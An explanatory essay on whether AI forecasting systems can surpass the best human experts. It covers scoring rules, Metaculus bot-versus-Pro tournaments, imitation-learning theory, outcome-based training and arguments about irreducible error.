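# Can AI systems outperform the best human experts on prediction tasks, or only match them?

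## What it means to match or outperform an expert

People have long relied on experts for predictions. Doctors judge whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, analysts estimate the odds of wars and election results, and scientists guess how an experiment will turn out. AI systems now do all of this. They match skilled people on some of these tasks, and researchers disagree about whether they can do much better or the best humans are already close to the limit.

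The question is most disputed in the forecasting of world events. The AI systems used there are "bots", programs that give a large language model a question and search results, then submit a probability. In July 2026, a widely read Astral Codex Ten blog post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argued that the best bots and the best human forecasters had become too close to tell apart. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from the institute's own benchmark. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, replied in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody had yet tested current systems and the company's forecasters on the same questions at the same time. A rival platform, Metaculus, does run such contests with its own forecasters. Wilson's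 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that in the latest contest, ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin far too small to distinguish from luck.

AI systems have come close to matching the best human experts, but whether they will outperform them remains open. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, expects them to keep improving, partly because some of their faults are mundane, such as failing to read certain web pages that people read easily. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best forecasters. He now works with a firm that builds forecasting bots, and Hatch's company sells human forecasts, so both have a stake in the answer.

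### Two arguments for a ceiling

Two different claims lie behind the idea that machines will stop at about the human level.

The imitation limit is the view that a model trained to reproduce expert judgments can at best match those experts, because its training treats every departure from their judgments as an error, even one that would have corrected a mistake.

The irreducible-error claim is that even a perfect reasoner would make some errors, because the available information does not settle the outcome. If skilled humans are already near that limit, no machine can beat them by much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that humans are near it in geopolitical forecasting, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

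Both claims lead to the same forecast about AI systems, which is probably why people conflate them, but either could be true without the other. Suppose a model learns to copy radiologists, and biopsies later reveal many tumours that the radiologists missed. Much better predictions would be possible, and only the imitation limit would be holding the model back. When predicting a fair coin, a model has no expert to imitate, yet nobody gets past 50% accuracy. Training on actual outcomes instead of expert predictions removes the premise of the imitation limit, but only better information can lower irreducible error.

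### What counts as a prediction task

A prediction task means giving an answer or a probability for something that the predictor does not yet know and that someone can later check. It may concern a future event, as when Metaculus asked in its spring 2026 tournament how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what American petrol would cost in April. It can also concern a present fact, as when a radiologist judges from a scan whether a patient has a tumour before the biopsy result arrives.

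Checking a forecast requires an exactly worded question. Astral Codex Ten tried out the question of whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Two AI systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. "Half as many colds" and "half as many people who catch one" are different events, so two forecasters with the same expectations about colds could give different probabilities.

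A success rate alone doesn't reveal much about a forecaster's skill. Someone who is right 85% of the time may be brilliant or may have had easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise. The main way to judge skill is therefore to have forecasters answer the same questions and compare their scores.

### The Brier score

The most common score for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library notes in *A Brief on Brier Scores*, so a forecaster with a score near 0.25 does no better than that.

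Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a simpler rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they put on the right answer, rewards exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the true probability of one in six scores about 0.139 on average, and 5% scores about 0.153. Statisticians call a rule "proper" when honest forecasts get the best average score. The 0.139 is an example of irreducible error, because nobody who knows only that the die is fair can do better in the long run.

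### Four kinds of human opponent

"Better than experts" can mean better than the average expert, the best individual expert, a team's combined forecast, or experts who have tools such as databases, statistical models or AI assistants. An AI system can win one of these comparisons and lose another. In the following invented example, three hydrologists and an AI system each estimate the chance that each of three rivers will flood, and all three rivers flood.

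| Forecaster | River 1 | River 2 | River 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist A | 40% | 80% | 80% | 0.147 |
| Hydrologist B | 80% | 30% | 80% | 0.190 |
| Hydrologist C | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.110 |
| Average of the three scores | | | | 0.149 |
| Team (middle forecast for each river) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.040 |
| Hydrologist C with upstream gauge readings | 80% | 80% | 75% | 0.048 |
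| Machine | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.090 |

The machine beats the average expert and each of the three hydrologists individually, but it loses to the median of their three forecasts. Each hydrologist misjudged a different river, so the median discards all three mistakes. If all three had misjudged River 1, the median would have been wrong there too. Hydrologist C also beats the machine once she has the gauge readings.

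Metaculus' spring tournament had 173 bots, and the top bot in a field that large got there partly by luck. To account for this, *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the organisers pick the ten-bot team on one set of questions and compare it with the humans on another. Bots also perform better as a team. The bot and human teams finished nearly level in that tournament, although nine of the ten human professionals placed above every individual bot.

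A "team" forecast can be the median of forecasts from people who never spoke, or it can come from people who argued with one another first. Metaculus lets its professionals see and discuss each other's forecasts before it takes the median. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, come from people who worked largely alone in 2024, and that teams do better. If that is right, an AI system could match the human forecasters on the benchmark and still do worse than the same people working together.

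Experts with tools are the hardest of the four to define, because the tools keep changing. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, raised people's accuracy by 24 to 28%. De Neufville adds that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A "human" score from 2026 may therefore reflect substantial help from AI, and a contest against people working without AI would have to forbid its use.

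### Superforecasters and Metaculus Pros

Most claims about the "best human forecasters" refer to one of two groups, which are not the same people.

Superforecasters came out of a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the winning strategy was to put each year's top performers together in elite teams. After the first year, these were the top 2%. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that they were selected by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. The main reason to think this selected for skill is that the superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, although one would expect such a group to slip back towards the average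 in the second year because luck contributes to a top ranking.

"Superforecaster" is now a registered trademark of Good Judgment, which recruits from its public site, Good Judgment Open. According to Hatch, a person must answer at least 100 questions there before the company will consider certifying them. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* lists accuracy, quality and "other factors" as the criteria.

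Metaculus chooses its Pro forecasters for their records on its own platform and for a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. In reply to Hatch, Metaculus stated that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions, that the median Pro has more than 900, and that each has, by its own estimate, ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform's forecasters. It compared the 176 with Good Judgment's 100, which is a little unfair because 100 is the minimum for being considered, while 176 is the record of the least experienced Pro hired. Hatch is right that Pros are not superforecasters, but the selection rules don't show which group is more accurate. A bot that matches one group has not necessarily matched the other.

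### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares bots with Pros on a logarithmic scale. The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two sides' log scores:

head-to-head score = 100 × (ln p(bots) − ln p(Pros)) = 100 × ln(p(bots) / p(Pros))

Here p is the probability each side gave to the actual outcome, so if a question resolves No, p is the probability that side gave to No. The formula is Metaculus's general "peer score" for the case of two participants. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

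The scores are easier to understand when the logarithm is converted back into a ratio. A score of −20, about where the bot team stood in the second quarter of 2025, means that on average the bots gave roughly 82% as much probability to what happened as the Pros did. If the Pros gave an outcome 50%, the bots would have given it 41%. The spring 2026 score of −1.25 corresponds to an average ratio of about 99%, or 49.4% against the Pros' 50%. The conversion is exact only for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For numeric questions, which made up 27 of the 99 in the spring comparison, Metaculus scores the height of a probability curve at the true value and uses a different scale.

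A single question can change the result substantially. Suppose the Pros give 1% to some event, the bots give 5%, and it happens. The bots gain 161 points, which over 99 questions moves the average by 1.6 points, more than the gap in spring 2026. A small difference on this scale is therefore weak evidence that either side is better. It is also weak evidence that they are equal, so a claim of parity needs a margin fixed in advance.

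### Calibration and discrimination

Brier and log scores combine two abilities that are worth distinguishing, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Harvard Kennedy School's *How Should Policymakers Use Forecasting?* reports that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist most closely associated with superforecasting, likewise bases good forecasting on calibration and "resolution".

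Good calibration is easy to achieve without knowing which events are more likely than others. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 bot tournament resolved Yes, so a program that answered 33% to every one of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22.

*Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, Metaculus' analysis of a tournament from the third quarter of 2024, illustrates both measures. The bots were clearly behind the Pros at the time. Events to which the bot team gave about 29% happened only 12% of the time, a calibration error that a simple downward adjustment much reduces. The Pros had calibration errors too. In the top fifth of their forecasts, with a median of 83%, the events happened 72% of the time. On discrimination, the Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did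 not, while the bots' was 21 points higher. A simple adjustment can't close that gap, because the bots lacked knowledge about which events would happen.

### Measures in medical studies

Medical studies usually report how well a doctor or model judges whether each patient is ill, using sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients correctly flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. The study's reference standard, such as a biopsy, determines who counts as ill.

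If 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a doctor who flags 90 of those 100 and clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. But she has also flagged 90 healthy patients, so half of her alarms are false. When a disease is rare, a doctor can score high on both measures and still raise many false alarms.

A model normally produces a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (ties count as half), so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC measures discrimination but not calibration, so halving all of a well-calibrated model's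 scores would make its risk estimates too low without changing its AUC.

A doctor who answers yes or no has one pair of sensitivity and specificity, so a study cannot compare her directly with a model's AUC. One fair method is to set the model's threshold before the test, aiming to match the doctor's specificity, and then compare their sensitivities. Otherwise, the results may not show which did better. If the model reaches 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity against the doctor's 90% and 90%, it finds two more cancers among the 1,000 patients but raises 45 more false alarms. Whether it has outperformed her depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy person.

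## Can a model that learns from experts become better than them?

Suppose a hospital's radiologists label a million scans, and a model learns to reproduce their answers perfectly. If 30% of the radiologists would call a certain harmless shadow a tumour, the model calls it a tumour 30% of the time. It learns their mistakes along with their knowledge, since the labels don't show which answers are wrong.

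*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a model with unlimited training examples, each answered by a randomly chosen expert. Training pushes the model to match the experts' answers as closely as possible, so it ends up giving each answer exactly as often as they do. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. This puts the limit on imitation lower than people usually assume. If three radiologists are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time.

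The proof assumes that the model picks its answers at random, in the proportions it learned, and that it learns only from the experts' answers. A model can exceed the limit if either assumption fails.

### Taking a vote

Suppose two chess players each find the right move in a position 40% of the time. Otherwise, one makes blunder A and the other makes blunder B. A model that has learned from both gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, the same as the players, but if it always plays the most likely move, it is right every time.

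A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model picks answers in the proportions it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues showed that a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts it learned from.

A vote can help a great deal. Suppose five experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Exactly three of them can be right in ten different ways and exactly four in five ways, so the chance that the majority is right is

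10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The five experts' majority vote is right 83.7% of the time, although no member does better than 70%. With 25 such experts, the figure is about 98%. This follows from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each member is wrong more often than right. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

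When a question has many possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most experts are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented fictional people and places and gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about them. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' true beliefs agreed, so they could outvote the false ones, which were scattered over many answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as the theorem predicts.

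### Errors that experts share

Abreu and colleagues made their experts' errors independent. Real experts often make the same mistakes because they read the same textbooks and look at the same evidence.

The effect is easiest to calculate for experts who estimate a number, where the counterpart of a vote is an average. Suppose each of n experts makes an error with variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if errors average out to zero), and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

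σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding experts shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. The table shows the remaining error variance as a share of a single expert's.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% | 60% |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described the same problem by calculating how many independent experts would provide as much information as a group of correlated ones. In this simple case, n experts with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand experts provide less information than four independent ones.

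Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the experts share. If every expert tends to overestimate a risk by five percentage points, so does their average, however many there are. The expected squared error of the average is the square of the bias plus the variance above. With a bias of 5 points, a σ of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3, this error falls from 125 for one expert to 62 for ten, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 55.

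Even perfectly careful experts make the same errors when they rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that juries and many expert panels normally do rely on shared evidence. If a scan makes a tumour look harmless, most of a hundred radiologists who study that scan will give the same wrong answer, and a model that learns from them will too.

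Some shared misconceptions are less of an obstacle, because people tend to write more about what they know. Most people may be wrong about a point of maritime law, but maritime lawyers write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues simulated this with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about their own fields, the model became accurate across all the fields. They also describe how a model could combine what different people know. If one expert knows which city a person was born in and another knows which country the city is in, the model may be able to name the country of birth, although neither expert could. Neither mechanism helps when the leading specialists are wrong.

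### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on games from Lichess, an online chess site where the average player has a rating of about 1500. They trained three models using only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers didn't give them the rules, the players' ratings, any assessment of the moves or the positions on the board. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

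The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, well above anyone they had learned from, but they did not surpass those players at a temperature of 1. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 reached only about the level of the best players in its data, even at low temperatures.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature of the weakest model raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment. Since different players blunder in different places, a vote among them removes many of these mistakes.

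Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because the players it learned from were too similar. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but that 1500 players fall short of 2000 because they lack knowledge that most others at their level lack too. The moves in the data were less varied when the rating cap was higher, which fits this explanation. This evidence is thin, however, because the researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. All three models also ended up near 1500, so the limit may partly come from the models themselves, which were small and had to play without being given the board position.

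An earlier chess model, Maia 1, provides some independent support for the main result. According to a blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024), also titled *Transcendence*, Maia 1 learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at about 1500, and the project began with this model.

The theory also covers a model that learns from a single expert. If the expert knows the right answer but sometimes makes random mistakes, the model can outperform her by leaving out the mistakes. Decades earlier, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had similarly found that formulas imitating clinicians predicted better than most of the clinicians did.

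These results show that a model can outperform the experts it imitates, but the gain is limited because voting removes only the errors that experts don't share. Zhang and colleagues caution that their work gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

### Predicting text and writing it

Another objection to the imitation limit is that language models are trained on a harder task than copying experts. They learn by predicting the next word of existing text, and predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023).

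One of his examples is a list where each line gives the product of two primes, then the primes themselves. The list is easy to write, because the writer picks the primes and multiplies them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. In science papers and news reports, too, the writer already has information that the model must predict. A scientist writes the results section after running the experiment, but a model that has read only the methods has to predict the results. Language models' training text therefore contains many outcomes as well as expert opinions, and a model that could predict those outcomes would get a better training score than one that had learned only what experts expected.

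Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. To predict which error a person will make, a model may need to understand both the right answer and the person. An actress can convincingly play a bad chess player without being bad at chess herself.

Commenters replied that the difficulty of a task does not show what a model will learn from it. A large lottery prize, for example, doesn't enable people to predict the winning numbers. A model has limited capacity, and training rewards whatever reduces its errors most easily. The easiest way to predict an expert's systematic mistake may be to reason in the same mistaken way, and nobody can predict a truly random slip. One reviewer objected that the post argued for the modest claim that the training task is prediction, but drew a much stronger conclusion about what the models are.

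Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the argument that imitating human text can't produce more than human ability, and his critics agree that this argument fails. Training on text doesn't inherently limit a model to the human level, but experiments are needed to show whether a given model has passed it.

A model may also be capable of more accurate predictions than the ones it outputs. If it continues a radiologist's report, the best continuation is what the radiologist would write, including any mistake she would make. Getting the model's most accurate prediction takes further training or a different prompt.

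### Training on outcomes

The most direct way for a model to become better than the experts is to train it on what actually happened instead of on their predictions. Suppose experts give a 70% chance to a type of event that happens half the time. A model that copies them will have an average Brier score of 0.29 on those events (lower is better). A model that learns from the outcomes can move towards 50%, which would bring its average score down to 0.25. AlphaGo Zero similarly learned Go from the results of games against itself, without using any human games.

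For forecasting, researchers mostly use reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer against the outcome, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A single outcome can reward a bad forecast, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, the answer that most overestimated its chance scores best. This noise averages out over many questions, and accurate probabilities get the best average Brier score.

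This takes thousands of questions, and waiting for events to happen is slow. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that asks about the next day's events and trains on the answers the following evening. Over five days, it had to discard about 36% of the questions because no answer was available on time. Most researchers instead use events that have already happened but are more recent than the model's training data, so the model still has to predict them.

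Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, produced such questions automatically. They took about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025 and had one language model write up to three questions about each. The questions, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, have a name or a place as the answer. A second model removed questions that were ambiguous or that the article didn't clearly answer. More than 40% of the questions it selected gave away the answer in their wording, so it rewrote or removed these. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the giveaways.

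The model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was small by current standards. It received up to five passages from news articles published at least a month before the answer was known, then gave its best guess and a probability q that the guess was right. The researchers scored this with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right
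- −q² if it is wrong

When trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence on about 40% of questions, because guessing on hard questions added little reward. If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess with 5% confidence earns only 0.0025 on average, compared with zero for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every correct guess, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525 and leaves the incentive to state an honest probability unchanged. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% of questions.

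They tested the trained model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that they had not used in training. On the Brier score, the small model beat GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters. It also named the right answer more often than a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, though some other large models did better. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it improved but remained behind a few larger models. News outlets sometimes report events late, so the answer to a "future" question may already have been public, which may have inflated all the models' scores on the news-based questions.

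In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on outcomes improved its forecasts more than averaging did. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 resolved questions and tested it on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the score only to 0.239, as one would expect if the forecasts shared most of their errors. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. However, the smaller model was barely better than answering 50% to every question before it was trained.

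Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, started from a stronger position. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), it reports training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, giving the model research gathered beforehand on each one. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. This put it slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. The trained model also made different errors from the others, which made its forecasts useful to combine with theirs. Two of the five forecasts in the best combination Mantic found came from this model.

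Unlike the experiments above, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the model choose its own evidence by searching news archives. The model was trained on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, usually at several dates before each event was decided. On new events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. The researchers then gave several other models the articles that the trained and untrained models had found. These models scored only 0.01 to 0.02 better with the trained model's articles. When the trained and untrained models were given identical articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities rather than from finding better evidence.

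### Limits of learning from outcomes

*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that rewarding a model for honest probabilities can make its calibration worse in practice. Ye and colleagues found that one cause is a common step in which the training program divides each answer's reward by the spread of rewards in its group. This changes how much different outcomes count and, in their experiments, made the forecasts too extreme. Leaving out the step improved the probabilities without significantly changing how often the model's top answer was right.

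A more basic worry is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already gives sometimes. Some researchers have found that it mostly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do, while others think it adds new abilities. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a model may need exponentially many scored answers to improve much on its starting point. This is probably a minor problem for yes-or-no forecasts, because a model that tries several probabilities will often try a better one. It could matter more for open-ended questions whose answers the model would never think of. Training on outcomes instead of expert answers also doesn't remove the experts' influence, because the model has already learned most of what it knows from human writing.

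So far, these experiments have mostly compared models with other models. The human comparisons use market prices, and the humans are still ahead. On average, Ye and colleagues' best model gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that Polymarket traders gave it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly beating the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. Both did a little worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189.

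The models had much less information than the traders, who could read the latest news, because researchers have to block any page that might reveal the outcome. In one of Afifi and colleagues' examples, the model had to estimate in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two of the pages the model tried to read, and its search returned an article from August 2024. The model then reasoned as if the 2024 election had not yet taken place. It estimated a 20% chance of a meeting, and none took place.

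## How much room is left above the experts

A model trained on outcomes can correct the experts' mistakes, but it won't gain much if the experts make few. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that experts leave little room for improvement in forecasting world events.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

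Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real tasks. They see speed as an important human weakness. Machines are far better than people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but most real tasks don't. When a job does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the fast part and people control the rest.

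They argue that in many other tasks, chance makes a lot of error unavoidable, and people are already "essentially near that limit". Their two examples are persuading people to act against their own interest and forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting these events, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

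People can be far from the best possible accuracy on a task even when much of the error is irreducible. Nobody can predict a die roll well, but someone who always gives a six a 50% chance does much worse than necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor need to show both that irreducible error is high and that trained forecasters are already near the limit, but they don't estimate how far from it those forecasters are.

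*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls the forecasting prediction baseless and says events are already falsifying it, because language models had passed the median member of the public and were catching up with superforecasters. But the prediction is wrong only if AI systems far outperform the best humans, so matching them would not disprove it.

The reply's objection to the point about speed is better. Human methods for predicting protein shapes had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and slow calculation had not caused the plateau. This is good evidence that people can be far from the limit without knowing it. It is weaker evidence about elections, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, which probably leaves little irreducible error.

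### Calculating the floor

Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability f. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is her own error. Over many questions, her expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) plus the average squared distance between her forecasts and the true chances.

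Now suppose that half of the questions have a true chance of 10% and half have a true chance of 90%. The floor is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An expert who is typically off by 10 percentage points scores 0.09 + 0.1² = 0.10, so even a perfect forecaster would beat her by only 0.01. The room above an expert depends on the kind of question as well as on the size of her errors:

| True chances | Floor | Expert off by 10 points | Expert off by 20 points |
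|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.290 |
| Half 30%, half 70% | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.250 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.130 |
| Half 2%, half 98% | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.060 |

An error of 10 percentage points in an expert's forecasts always adds 0.01 to their expected Brier score. That is 4% of the score when every event has a 50% chance of happening, but about a third of it when each event is either nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to.

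Whether a difference of 0.01 is meaningful depends partly on how "meaningful" is defined. In the 10-and-90 case, a perfect forecaster would lead an expert who said 20% and 80% by about 3.7 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, roughly three times the gap between the Pros and the bots in spring 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people are often poorly calibrated, and say it is unclear how much to allow for this. An expert who says 20% when the chance is 10%, and 80% when it is 90%, knows which events are likely. A simple formula that moved her forecasts further from 50% would remove all of her error. A machine with the same knowledge and better calibration would reliably beat her over enough questions, and it isn't clear whether that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

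The best forecasters probably leave little room for improvement. In the 2024 Metaculus tournament, the highest fifth of the Pros' forecasts were about 11 percentage points too high, which worsened their Brier score by about 0.012 on those questions, or 0.002 averaged over all questions.

Teams with simple statistical tools can also correct such errors themselves. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters in a geopolitical tournament. The market was more accurate than a plain average of the forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result, so even the market price left room for improvement.

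### Better evidence lowers the floor

The argument's main weakness is that p depends on what the forecaster knows. A coin that has already landed has a 50% chance of being heads for someone who hasn't looked and a 0% or 100% chance for someone who has.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among cases that look identical in the available data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for those cases. A better method, whether used by an algorithm or a human expert, can reduce only learning error, and lowering irreducible error requires different data.

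In the 10-and-90 case, suppose that someone who reads the local press can divide the 10% events into two kinds. Four-fifths of them have a 2% chance and one-fifth have a 42% chance. The average is still 10%, so the original forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but the floor for these events is now

0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.064

If she can divide the 90% events in the same way, the floor for the whole set falls from 0.09 to 0.064. This reduction of 0.026 from using the local press is more than twice the improvement from correcting all of the first expert's errors.

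An AI system that can read thousands of pages in many languages could therefore beat experts who make perfect use of what they have read. But extra evidence helps only if the forecaster knows what it means. Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding more kinds of data lowers irreducible error but can raise learning error, because there are more combinations to learn about from the same number of cases.

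Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that some uncertainty is only missing information. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was close to 0% or 100%, and more measurements resolved it. They contrast this with an analyst's 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade, which they think further observation is unlikely to settle. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, quotes this passage and objects that people can't tell how random the world is from a position of limited understanding. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the world is less random than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

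### Alexander and Reeves on forecasting

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case" in his July 2026 post on AI forecasters. He wrote that if AI systems level off at the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, and that if the systems keep improving, people should expect the same elsewhere.

Daniel Reeves disagreed in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. A game between two top sports teams is close to a coin toss, and even a very intelligent forecaster can't do much better than a simple rule such as giving the higher-ranked team a 60% chance of winning. Over the next couple of years, he expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters, though he says this may not hold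 for a true superintelligence.

Reeves nevertheless rejects the wider conclusion that Narayanan and Kapoor draw. He expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things and considers forecasting an exception. He thinks judging AI in general by its forecasting is like concluding that superintelligence won't matter because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck.

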